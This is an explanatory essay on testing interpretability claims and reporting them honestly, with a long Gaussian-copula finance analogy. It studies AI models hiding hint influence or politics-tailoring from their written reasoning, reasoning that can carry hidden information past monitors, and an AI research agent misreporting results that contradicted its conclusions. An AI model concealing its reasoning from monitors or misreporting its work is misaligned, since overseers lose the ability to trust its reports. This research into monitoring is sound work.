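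Methods can also improve on the proxy task without getting better at the real problem. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely favourable review of the DeepMind post, warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. This seems to happen with unlearning, which means training a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Developers can judge unlearning by whether the model does worse on questions about the hazardous subject. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge, partly by comparing their neurons with those of the original models. Most of the methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

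## Checking explanations written in words

An explanation in words may be the reasoning a model writes before it answers or a description decoded from its internal activity. Either is harder to test than a circuit diagram because it usually doesn't identify parts of the network that a researcher can disable or patch.

### The hint test

Written reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer. Researchers can test for this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the written reasoning should include that influence.

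In 2023, Turpin and others ran an early version of this test and found that models followed cues, such as an expert's suggested answer, without mentioning them (recounted in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the length of the reasoning is not a sign that it is candid.

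Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

The rates also depend on what counts as a mention. Young cites earlier work in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates depend on which text the researchers read as well. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. The reasoning referred to the hint in 88% of them and the final answer in only 33%, so an overseer who sees only answers would miss most of the references. But a keyword match doesn't show that the model disclosed the hint's influence. A model can write that the professor suggests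 C, write that it will work the problem out independently, and then produce an argument for C that it would not have produced without the hint.

Some switches also happen by chance. Suppose 40 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, or 25%. If five of the other 30 answers would have switched on a second run without the hint, the hint caused only 35 switches, and the rate is 29%. Researchers should rerun the questions without the hint as a baseline.

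Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's political views. To pass, the reasoning had to state that the model was tailoring its answer to those views, not just mention them. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or, in the same words, in the result of a tool call, as it might when an AI agent searches someone's email.

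In every model, the decision to tailor the answer to the user's views appeared in the reasoning less often when the evidence of those views came through a tool. It also appeared less often when the model had to infer the views from raw emails or browsing history instead of reading a summary. The share of answers that followed the user's views with no record of the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came through a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, so their results may be too optimistic for agents.

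### When written reasoning is still useful

Young credits Baker and others (2025) with the argument that written reasoning can be very informative for monitoring even when it is unfaithful. A monitor needs only text that helps it catch bad behaviour, not a full account of how a model reached its answer.

The reply is strongest for hard tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to plan a long cyberattack that way, just as most people can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) supports this distinction. It compared a model's reasoning on 100 questions with and without a cue suggesting an answer, and found that far fewer steps affected the outcome when the cue was present. The hint test may therefore examine reasoning mainly where the model needs it least. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026)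 inserted errors into reasoning to see whether they affected what followed, and it also links the reasoning's causal role to task difficulty.

Researchers can measure how much a model needs its written reasoning by making it answer without any. If it solves 80% of a set of tasks with reasoning and 5% without, at least 75 of every 80 successes depended on writing something. A monitor that reads the reasoning then has a decent chance of seeing the steps that led to the answer. The chance is lower if the model solves 70% without reasoning.

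Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, the text may not mean what it appears to mean, since models can be trained to hide information in ordinary-looking reasoning. The benefit of reading it can also be small. In the experiment by Gema and colleagues, an AI monitor tried to detect answers tailored to a user's politics. Showing the monitor the reasoning as well raised its AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 when the evidence of those politics was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the evidence came through a tool. Tailoring answers to a user's politics is an easy task, though, so this result is weak evidence about tasks that require long plans.

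If the original reasoning is available, an overseer should prefer it to an explanation the model gives afterwards. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' reasoning, which changed their answers, and then asked the models to explain those answers. When the inserted text was blatantly out of place, Qwen3-235B disclosed the text's influence only 17.9% of the time.

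### From activity to words and back

Since models are unreliable witnesses to their own activity, researchers have trained separate models to describe it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to explain. The first copy, the *verbaliser*, receives the internal activity at one layer and one point in a text, and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second, the *reconstructor*, sees only this description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. The score is

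1 − (rebuilding error / error from always guessing the average activity).

A score of 0 means the description was no help, and 1 means the reconstructor recovered the activity perfectly. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The score does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that had produced the activity. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. The descriptions sound like sensible accounts of a model's thinking partly because they began as summaries of its input.

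The method has still produced real discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian before anything in the conversation seemed to suggest it. This lead prompted the researchers to look for faulty training data, and the evidence came from the examples they found, which paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

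### A high score with false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions often contain false details, and they read the descriptions for recurring themes. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report that 64% of claims about themes held up for Opus 4.6, compared with 28% of claims about people, places and other entities and 24% of claims about details.

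*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that the score depended on a description's general meaning but little on most of its specific details. The test used a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The autoencoder's descriptions scored 0.84 on a similar scale. An AI editor replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one, and the reconstructor tried again using the edited description. Of the 1,517 claims tested, only about 2% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed. Paraphrasing the whole description lowered the score only to 0.75, but blanking out the content words lowered it to 0.04.

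The 2% is a lower bound. In a related check, Dingeto's method detected a topic known to be in the activity only 28% of the time. If it detected claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%. The low share means that a high score is almost no evidence for any one claim. The other 98% of the claims aren't necessarily false, because a claim can be true without affecting the score.

Zhang and Turner got a similar result by sabotaging the training. They trained one autoencoder on false statements in place of Claude's sensible summaries. It finished with a score of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, although an AI judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible. The judge found just 7.6% of the normal one's claims plausible, far below the rate for Anthropic's, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem for larger models. In a more encouraging experiment, they ended every training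 summary with a declaration that Carthage must be destroyed. Further training removed the declaration completely within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

### Private codes

False wording can also raise the score if the verbaliser and reconstructor give it the same meaning. Suppose the verbaliser swapped "harmful" and "harmless" everywhere, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The score would be the same, but an overseer would misread every description that used either word. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no such relabelling can change a score based only on reconstruction.

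Dingeto found codes like this in small models trained on artificial stories. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description said she was at a market with a mirror, but still scored 0.94. Replacing "market" or "mirror" made the score worse, so the reconstructor was relying on the false words. Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. When an independently trained reconstructor read the descriptions, most of the coded words no longer affected the score, but the true words still did.

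It is less clear whether private codes arise in autoencoders that people use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. These changes would probably have broken a code based on exact wording, but the score fell only slightly. Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors of two published autoencoders, one for Qwen and one for Gemma. For Qwen's, the original reconstructor did no better than the replacement. For Gemma's, the original did better in one test, but this advantage reversed when the true statements were worded differently. Private codes are proven to be possible, but false detail is a better-documented problem.

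### Can a reader tell a true account from a false one?

Denamganaï also tested the descriptions on the task an overseer would use them for. An AI judge read a description of Qwen's activity and had to pick the true account of a conversation from a list. In one version of the test, the false accounts came from other conversations, and in the other, they were copies of the true account with one or two facts changed. The table shows the share of false accounts that the judge ranked below the true one, so guessing would score 0.5.

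| What the judge read | Accounts of other conversations | Accounts with changed facts | Changed facts, judge given the wrong conversation's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 |
| The autoencoder's description | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 |

The judge could usually tell which conversation a description belonged to, but the description barely helped it tell true facts from false ones. The baseline, in the last column, is above 0.5 because the lists themselves contained some clues. Most of the difference between 0.615 and chance came from those clues rather than from the description. Gemma's descriptions helped about twice as much, but still far less than reading the conversation.

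An overseer who has the conversation doesn't need a description of it, so Denamganaï added a test of whether a hint had caused a model's answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions without writing any reasoning. A probe could partly detect the hint's effect from the models' internal activity, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87, but none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The descriptions came from a single point in each text, just before the answer, so descriptions from other points might have done better.

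As a remedy, Dingeto proposes training the model being explained so that a probe can still easily read chosen facts from it. In a small language model, this training let a probe distinguish the verbaliser's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, up from 0.82. The method protects only the facts that developers choose in advance, and it stops working if later training omits this objective.

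### Checking claim by claim

A researcher can check any explanation in words by splitting it into separate claims, deriving from each a prediction that could turn out wrong, and testing that prediction without relying on the explanation. In a case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The table splits what the descriptions suggested into three claims. The last prediction could be tested, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

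| Claim | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model had already worked out 491 | Features for numbers ending in 91 are active before the tool replies | Supported |
| It used that answer instead of the tool's | Its own answer influences the output and the tool's doesn't | Partly supported: it drew on both, but more on its own |
| It meant to deceive the user | It reports the conflict if told that the user can see the tool's output | Not tested |

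The researchers thought the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive, because references to deception appeared only at the answer. A report on this case should say that the explanation contained three claims, that two were tested, and that one of those two held only in part. Otherwise, a reader might take the support for the first claim as support for the third.

The researcher should include untested claims in the total because they are often the important ones. Claims about the input are easy to check, while claims about a model's aims are hard. If there are too many claims to test, the researcher should test a random sample.

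The edits used in a test also need checking. One AI editor that Dingeto tried changed only the intended claim in 68% of its edits. Most of its other edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times as important to the score as they were. It also helps to test claims from a description of an unrelated input for comparison. If "the user wants practical advice" holds for half of all conversations, confirming it is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

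The prediction should also fail if a more mundane explanation is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to measure whether Claude believed it was being tested. As they had predicted, the measure fell when they made test prompts more realistic. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that it would also have fallen if the activity merely represented how artificial the prompt looked. Researchers could separate these explanations by using real requests that look artificial, such as automatically generated forms, and tests that look natural but contain a plain statement that they are tests.

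## The Gaussian copula: how a partial model of credit risk came to be trusted

Even the best checks do little good if people keep relying on a result after specialists have found its faults. Before the financial crisis of 2007–8, banks and credit rating agencies (companies that grade how likely debts are to be repaid) used a family of models called the *Gaussian copula* to estimate the risk of large pools of loans. Many of the specialists who built and used these models thought them badly flawed. In 2009, *Wired* magazine described the Gaussian copula as the formula that killed Wall Street.

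### Slicing a pool of loans

Suppose a bank puts a thousand loans into a pool and sells investors the right to the repayments. If every investor bought an equal share, they would all bear the same risk. The bank can instead divide the pool into slices, called *tranches*, that take losses in a fixed order. The result is a *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil Is in the Tails*, give these typical sizes:

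| Tranche | Share of the pool | Loses money once defaults pass | Typical rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 80% | 20% of the pool | AAA, the highest |
| Mezzanine | 15% | 5% of the pool | BBB, a modest grade |
| Equity | 5% | 0% | None |

The loans in the pool might deserve only a BBB rating on average, yet four fifths of the money is now in a tranche rated AAA. The higher rating can be legitimate because the other two tranches protect the senior one, but whether they protect it enough depends on whether the loans default together.

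If each loan has a 5% chance of default and the defaults are independent, the chance that more than 20 loans out of 100 default is about one in 50 million. If the loans all default together or not at all, the chance is one in 20. The average loss is 5% of the pool in both cases, so the owner of the senior tranche can't judge the risk of large losses from the average. Real loans fall somewhere between these extremes, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once but doesn't make them all default.

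### The one-factor model

A *copula* is a function that joins separate probabilities into a joint one. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that one borrower defaults by time *x*, and *G*(*y*) is the probability that another defaults by time *y*, the probability that both happen is

*C*(*F*(*x*), *G*(*y*)),

where *C* is the copula. For independent borrowers, *C* just multiplies the two probabilities. Formally, a copula is the joint distribution of several quantities, each of which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any copula will fit any set of separate probabilities, so knowing each borrower's risk doesn't determine which copula is right.

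The *Gaussian* copula borrows its link between the borrowers from the bell curve. In the simplest version, each loan gets a score of

√*ρ* · *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *Z*.

*M* is the state of the economy, which is the same for every loan. *Z* is the borrower's own luck, drawn separately for each loan. Both come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the weights ensure that the score does too. Any two scores then have a correlation of *ρ*. A loan defaults if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(*p*), the point with a share *p* of the bell curve's area to its left. For a 5% chance of default, that point is −1.645.

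In a very large pool, the borrowers' individual luck averages out, so the share of loans that default depends only on *M*. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, a history of these models, trace this special case to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who worked it out in the 1980s. The chance that more than a share *x* of the loans default is

Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − *ρ*) · Φ⁻¹(*x*)) / √*ρ*),

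where Φ converts a point on the bell curve back into a probability.

With *p* = 5%, *ρ* = 0.1 and *x* = 20%, the level at which the senior tranche starts to lose money, the expression in brackets is (−1.645 + 0.798)/0.316, or −2.68. The tranche therefore loses money only if the economy is at least 2.68 standard deviations worse than average, which has a probability of about 0.4%. The table shows how this probability changes under other assumptions.

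| Chance that each loan defaults | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 11.9% | 16.0% |

Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.4 makes a loss on the senior tranche about 16 times as likely, although the average loss on the pool stays at 5%. Doubling the default rate at the lowest correlation has an even larger effect. An analyst who assumed a default rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.1, when the true values were 10% and 0.4, would put the chance of a loss on the senior tranche at one in 270 instead of one in six.

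Both numbers have to be estimated. Vasicek had almost no data on how closely companies' fortunes moved together, and MacKenzie and Spears report that this correlation was still hard to estimate twenty years later.

### Disasters that come in pairs

The Gaussian copula can also mislead even when the correlation is right, because it has no *tail dependence*. Tail dependence is the probability that one quantity is extreme, given that another is equally extreme, as the definition of "extreme" gets stricter. For the Gaussian copula, this probability shrinks to zero for any correlation below 1, so sufficiently severe disasters look almost independent.

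Donnelly and Embrechts compared the Gaussian copula with another formula, the Gumbel copula. They set both to give a correlation of about 0.7 and drew 5,000 pairs of numbers from each. Both numbers were more than two standard deviations above average in 43 of the Gaussian pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs, and more than three above in one Gaussian pair and five Gumbel pairs.

Those last counts are tiny, but we can calculate the exact probabilities. With the Gaussian copula, if one number is more than two standard deviations above average, there is a 32% chance that the other is too. At three standard deviations, the chance falls to 17%. With the Gumbel copula, it is 59% at both levels. The two formulas link the quantities equally strongly overall, but their probabilities for a crisis differ by a factor of three or more. Crises are rare, so there is little data for choosing between the formulas.

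### From widowed spouses to bond traders

The idea of using copulas for credit risk came from life insurance. People are more likely to die soon after losing a spouse, so an insurer that treats a couple's deaths as independent misprices a pension that pays until both are dead. In the 1990s, three actuarial researchers used copulas to correct for this and found that the correction lowered the value of such pensions by about 5%. One of them had taught alongside David Li, a statistician who later worked for banks. Li saw that a company's default was like a death, and that companies' defaults were linked the way spouses' deaths are.

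In *On Default Correlation*, Li (2000) takes each company's chance of default from market prices. Li acknowledges that the problem of combining those chances "has no unique solution" and describes several copulas. The main examples use the Gaussian copula, which J.P. Morgan's risk software, CreditMetrics, already used implicitly, and take their correlations from that software.

The paper also shows how much the correlation matters, using the example of a contract that pays a dollar if any of five companies defaults within two years. If the companies default independently, the contract is worth 58 cents. If they always default together, it is worth 16 cents, because a default among the five is then no more likely than a default by a single company.

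The Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence was public knowledge before Li's paper was published. Embrechts had pointed it out in a talk at Columbia University in March 1999. During the coffee break, Li told him that he had started using copulas and wanted to apply them to the new credit products.

The model spread quickly, partly because it was easy to run. Standard & Poor's released a version in November 2001 that could simulate 100,000 scenarios on a PC in about two and a half minutes. Donnelly and Embrechts report that all three main rating agencies had adopted it by the end of 2004. Most of the agencies' versions were closer to CreditMetrics than to Li's paper, because they modelled whether a company defaulted within a period rather than when it defaulted.

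In 2003 and 2004, banks created standard tranches based on fixed lists of companies, which many firms could trade at published prices. Traders could now also use the Gaussian copula in reverse, starting with a tranche's price and calculating the correlation that would produce it, called the *implied correlation*. This made the correlation, which had been a guess, look like something people could observe.

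The model also failed a test against the prices. Correlation is supposed to be a property of the pool, so the prices of all its tranches should imply the same correlation. Instead, the safest tranches consistently implied a higher correlation than the middle ones. Traders called this the *correlation skew* and adjusted the model to fit it.

### May 2005

A more expensive failure followed. Many hedge funds had sold insurance against losses on equity tranches and bought insurance against losses on mezzanine ones. They used the model to choose the amounts, so that if companies' creditworthiness generally rose or fell, gains on one side would offset losses on the other. They collected more for the insurance they sold than they paid for the insurance they bought, so the trade looked like steady income.

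On 5 May 2005, Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to below investment grade. The trade didn't protect against bad news that was specific to two companies. *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports that a large fund then seems to have started closing its positions. That raised the price of insurance on equity tranches and lowered it on mezzanine ones, so funds with the same trade lost on both sides, and their attempts to get out made the losses worse. On some days, the standard model couldn't reproduce the market's prices with any value for the correlation.

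It isn't clear how far faith in the model was to blame. One banker told the *Financial Times* that people had thought the models almost infallible. A specialist MacKenzie interviewed in January 2007 thought this was nonsense, because everyone in the business knew that the two sides balanced only if nothing else changed.

The problem was public at the time. In September 2005, the *Wall Street Journal* ran a front-page article, *How a Formula Ignited Market That Burned Some Big Investors* (Whitehouse, 2005), that put the hedge funds' losses at hundreds of millions of dollars. The article also quoted a warning from Li about the model: "The most dangerous part is when people believe everything coming out of it."

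### Why specialists kept using a model they disliked

MacKenzie and Spears drew on 114 interviews with people who built, used or traded on these models. Eight of the interviews with modellers predate the crisis. Five of those eight included an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four of the opinions were negative. The fifth modeller, the most junior, liked its flexibility and speed but conceded that it tended to underestimate extreme events. One critic called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation", meaning that it joined up known prices without explaining them.

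Five people are a small sample, and the losses of 2005 may have influenced their views. But hindsight about the 2008 crash can't have influenced them, and it is a serious problem with almost everything people said about the model later.

People had practical reasons to keep using the Gaussian copula. Two CDOs are hard to compare, and the implied correlation gave traders a common way to describe them. If two firms reached a deal late in the day, they could agree on an implied correlation of 12% and work out the price the next morning, even if the market had moved overnight. In 2004, J.P. Morgan tried to get everyone to quote prices with Vasicek's simple version of the model. One person involved recalled thinking that if everyone agreed on it, "it didn't matter whether it was a good model or not".

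Money was a stronger reason. A CDO deal might last ten years, and traders wanted the bank to count all the expected profit on the first day to raise their bonuses that year. MacKenzie and Spears explain that auditors would allow this only if the bank could show what the deal was worth and that it had covered the risks. In practice, this meant using the same model as everyone else. Each month, a data service called Totem also asked banks to price imaginary CDOs and told them how their prices compared with the average, so a bank with an unusual model would stand out.

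A modeller described what would happen to someone who invented a much better model. Other firms would still set prices with the old one, so the inventor's trades might lose money for years, and the inventor would probably have left the bank before events proved the new model right. J.P. Morgan invented the version that became the market standard but didn't use it internally until a year later, when everyone else already did.

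People kept using the model even after the crisis. From 2007, there were many more days on which no correlation could make the model match the price of insurance on the safest tranches. Until then, users had generally assumed that lenders would recover 40% of what a bankrupt company owed them. They changed this assumption so that recoveries were lower in a bad economy and kept the rest of the model, which then fit prices on most days.

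### How the largest losses arose

The sophisticated desks that MacKenzie and Spears studied lost a great deal, but not enough to bring down a large bank. Such a bank can survive losing a billion dollars, and destroying one would have taken something like $20–50 billion. Losses of that size came from CDOs built from mortgages, on which Citigroup lost $34 billion, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

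To build these CDOs, banks first pooled mortgages and divided each pool into tranches. They then combined mezzanine tranches, often rated BBB, from many such pools into a new pool and divided that into tranches too. Most of the new pool was rated AAA.

The rating agencies used different teams to assess the two stages. The team that rated the second pool treated the mortgage tranches in it much like companies. Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between tranches backed by the same type of mortgage, the same figure it used for two companies in one industry.

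The one-factor model shows why this was a mistake. Suppose the second pool contains a large number of mezzanine tranches, each with a 2% chance of failing. In the model, the share of a large mortgage pool that defaults depends only on the economy. If all the mortgage pools are alike and depend on the same economy, their tranches all fail together, so the chance that more than half of them fail is also 2%, or one in 50. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives one in 11,000. Real mortgage pools differed from each other, so their tranches would not all have failed at once, but the first round of slicing had already removed most of the loan-specific risk that pooling averages out.

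The default rates were also too low. The agencies estimated them from past defaults, but the records for subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) covered only years when house prices rose almost continuously and there was one fairly mild recession. Li had argued in his paper for taking default rates from market prices instead, partly because future rates can differ from past ones.

Many buyers did no analysis of their own. In February 2009, MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model the firm had used, and got a blank stare. Checking would have been a huge job. Donnelly and Embrechts cite an estimate that the contracts behind a CDO built from 150 tranches of other CDOs ran to 22,500 pages, not counting the contracts for the CDO itself.

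Others understood the ratings very well and exploited them. Many investment managers could buy only securities with good ratings, so a high-yielding security with an AAA rating was easy to sell. Two interviewees had used software to search for the highest-yielding pool that would still get a large AAA tranche. High yields usually mean high risk, so they were in effect searching for risks that the agencies' models had missed. This practice also created demand for more mortgages of doubtful quality. MacKenzie and Spears argue that using the models this way helped produce the wave of simultaneous defaults to which the models had assigned a very low probability.

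### Was the formula to blame?

In the *Wired* article, the journalist Felix Salmon predicted that Li's formula would "go down in history as instrumental in causing the unfathomable losses". He was a little milder the next day in a radio interview, Marketplace's *did math formula cause financial crisis* (2009). He said the trouble was that everyone used the formula, and that if only a few people had used it, they would have lost money and the system would have been fine.

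Donnelly and Embrechts call it "entirely unjustified" to put much of the blame on the model or to suggest that few people knew its limits. They have a point about the limits, which the academic literature, the specialist press and the *Journal* had all described. They defend mathematics more than they defend this model, which they consider too simple and say "fails miserably exactly when one needs it". They think that if buyers had tested the prices with other copulas, many would have avoided the AAA tranches.

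MacKenzie and Spears reject both the focus on Li and the idea that the formula caused the crisis by itself. The rating agencies had only partly adopted Li's version by the time of the crisis, and their earlier, simpler models would have given similar ratings. The same family of models also had very different effects on a bank's trading desk, where traders hedged their positions every day, and at a rating agency, where ratings determined who could buy a security.

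Other critics spread the blame more widely. Wilmott's *Copulas and Cults* complains that the copula gives very different answers when its assumptions change, but considers poor training and herd behaviour in finance far more serious. A guest blog post at Scientific American, *The Real, and Simple, Equation That Killed Wall Street*, objects to the simple story that clever people with equations fooled everyone else.

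The worked example supports MacKenzie and Spears. With a default rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.4, the Gaussian copula puts the chance of a loss on the senior tranche at 16%, which would have alarmed investors. A better copula would still have given reassuring results with default rates based on the assumption that house prices would keep rising. The Gaussian copula's lack of tail dependence, the fault mathematicians mention most, was a real one, but the assumptions people fed into the formula probably did more damage. Salmon was right, though, that a shared model is more dangerous than a private one, because everyone makes the same mistake at the same time.

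### How far the comparison with interpretability goes

These writers were discussing finance, so the comparison with neural network interpretability is an analogy, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

Credit rating and neural network interpretability both reduce complicated work to a summary that anyone can read. A AAA rating doesn't show the correlation or default rate assumed in calculating it. Similarly, a circuit's score doesn't show how the researchers removed the rest of the network, although that choice can change the score drastically. In both cases, a reader can't tell how much the result would change if one assumption were different.

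Experts' doubts also failed to reach the people who relied on the summary, and the caveats on AI research can get lost in the same way. Many specialists disliked the copula because it didn't fit the prices of company debt or didn't meet their standards for a proper model. But an investor who had heard all these complaints would still not have learned that the assumed mortgage default rates were too low. An overseer likewise needs to hear the doubts that bear on the decision, which a long list of technical limitations may not include.

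The incentives are similar too. Traders earned their bonuses long before anyone knew how a deal would turn out, and rating agencies advised banks on how to design the products they then rated. An AI company that wants to release a model also produces much of the evidence about whether it should. Developers could even repeat something like the search for risky pools that would still get an AAA rating, even without intending to. If they keep adjusting a model until an interpretability check finds nothing wrong, they may end up with a model whose faults the check can't detect.

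The comparison is weaker on feedback. Banks saw market prices every day, and twice those prices showed plainly that the standard model didn't fit. Overseers get no such signal about an explanation of a network. But much of the banks' feedback reflected only whether they agreed with each other, and nobody could make American house prices fall to test the model. Researchers, by contrast, can experiment on a network before its release by disabling a component, planting a fault or trying a new dataset, so an overseer who asks for a test can often get one.

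Interpretability also has no industry-wide number equivalent to the copula's correlation. Researchers don't even agree on what the denominator should be when they report the percentage of a network they have explained. Without a shared measure, companies are less likely to all make the same mistake at once, but each can pick the measure that makes its own model look best understood.

Nobody has documented a disaster caused by trusting an interpretability result, so we can't use the history of the copula to estimate how likely one is. There may be no documented case partly because little depends on such results so far. Credit ratings mattered because rules and mandates stopped many investors from buying low-rated securities. By contrast, an overseer deciding whether to release a model can treat an interpretability finding as one piece of evidence among many, and ignore it if it seems weak.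 If regulators ever made a particular interpretability score a condition of release, companies would have the same reason to aim for that score as banks had to aim for AAA.

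## Writing the report

An interpretability report can mislead an overseer even if all its numbers are right, because researchers often describe their results more strongly than their methods support.

### How often wording outruns the method

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure this in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They used the three grades of evidence (association, intervention and counterfactual) to rate both the method behind each claim and the wording of the result. For example, a probe establishes only an association, so "a probe predicts refusal" matches its method. Calling something "the circuit" counts as a claim of the highest grade, because it implies that there is no other circuit.

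Of the 185 scorable claims, 99 (53.5%) used wording stronger than the method supported. The wording was one grade too strong in 76 claims and two grades too strong in 23. In those 23, the researchers had found an association but described it in words of the highest grade. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the overstatement. Papers on circuits had the highest average rate (64%), and papers on practical applications had the lowest (35%).

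The 53.5% is a rough figure. Claude Opus 4.5 did the rating under human supervision. When seven language models repeated the rating with identical instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus, one of the seven, gave 42% this time. All seven gave the wording the same grade in only about a third of cases. When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or the word "the", the rate fell to 47%.

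The models also counted "may encode" the same as "encodes", though the main rater noted a hedge in only three of the 99 claims. The study therefore measures what a hurried reader could take from a sentence, not what the researchers believed or whether their findings are right. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the rate as evidence that the field's results are untrustworthy.

### Six common slips

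Joshi and colleagues list six slips that recur. The last column of the table suggests a safer wording for each.

| Evidence | Common wording | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts a concept | The model "encodes" the concept | A probe can read the concept from this layer |
| An autoencoder feature is active on examples of a concept | The model "represents" the concept | The feature is active on these examples |
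| An attention head gives certain words a high weight | The head "performs" the task | The head gives these words a high weight during the task |
| Patching some parts changes the answer | This is "the circuit" | Patching these parts changes the answer on these prompts |
| Steering a feature changes the output | The feature "controls" the behaviour | Turning up the feature makes the behaviour more common |
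| Disabling a part weakens a behaviour | The part is "necessary" | Disabling the part weakens the behaviour on these prompts |

Another mistake is to write that a layer "stores" a fact when the evidence is causal tracing or a successful edit, because edits often work just as well at other layers.

"Encodes" causes the most confusion, because people disagree about how strong a claim it is. Joshi and colleagues' instructions for rating the 186 claims in their audit put it in the highest grade, but their checklist for researchers treats it as a claim of association. If a researcher used a probe to support the claim that a model encodes a concept, the claim would therefore be two grades too strong in the audit but would pass the checklist. Mechanistic Validity's web page *How to Audit a Claim* puts the word on a middle level.

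The meaning of "encodes" also affects the headline figure. If all 23 of the two-grade differences came from "encodes" and similar verbs, and those verbs claim only an association, the rate of overstated claims would be at most 41%. Researchers can avoid the dispute over what "encodes" means by not using it.

Joshi and colleagues also name two papers whose wording fits their evidence well, one evaluating sparse autoencoders and the other describing probes in a commercial product. The verbs in both papers mostly describe how well a method worked, for instance that probes failed to generalise, rather than what the model does internally. Making the method or the experiment the subject of the sentence is easy to copy and prevents most of the slips in the table.

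### Missing assumptions and contradicted conclusions

A causal claim also depends on assumptions, such as that a patch did not open a dormant route through the network. Lin and Liu searched ten papers and found that six discussed some of their assumptions, but none had a section dedicated to them. They judged that five of the ten used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without explaining what must be true for the score to support it.

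In a second audit, Lin and Liu had two people rate 30 papers, and they report that none of these had a dedicated section either. But the raters saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract can't show whether the paper has such a section, so "0 of 30" is itself a stronger claim than the method allows. The audit is more informative about scores that stand in for assumptions, which the raters could at least partly judge from an abstract. They found such scores in 19 or 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements.

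Sometimes a conclusion contradicts the result it is based on. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used an AI evaluator that could run code to check 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by an AI research agent and 10 by people. Of these projects, 80% failed at least one check of whether the plan, evidence and conclusions were consistent with each other. That figure makes the problem sound worse than it is, because a project was counted if it failed any one of nine such checks in any of three runs.

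The individual cases are more worrying. In one project, the AI agent repeated the work on the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. Its circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, so on average the circuit slightly favored the wrong one, but the agent concluded that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. In another, the agent claimed a circuit was important, although removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts. In a third, the agent calculated a score from the first 20 examples without mentioning that it had left out the rest.

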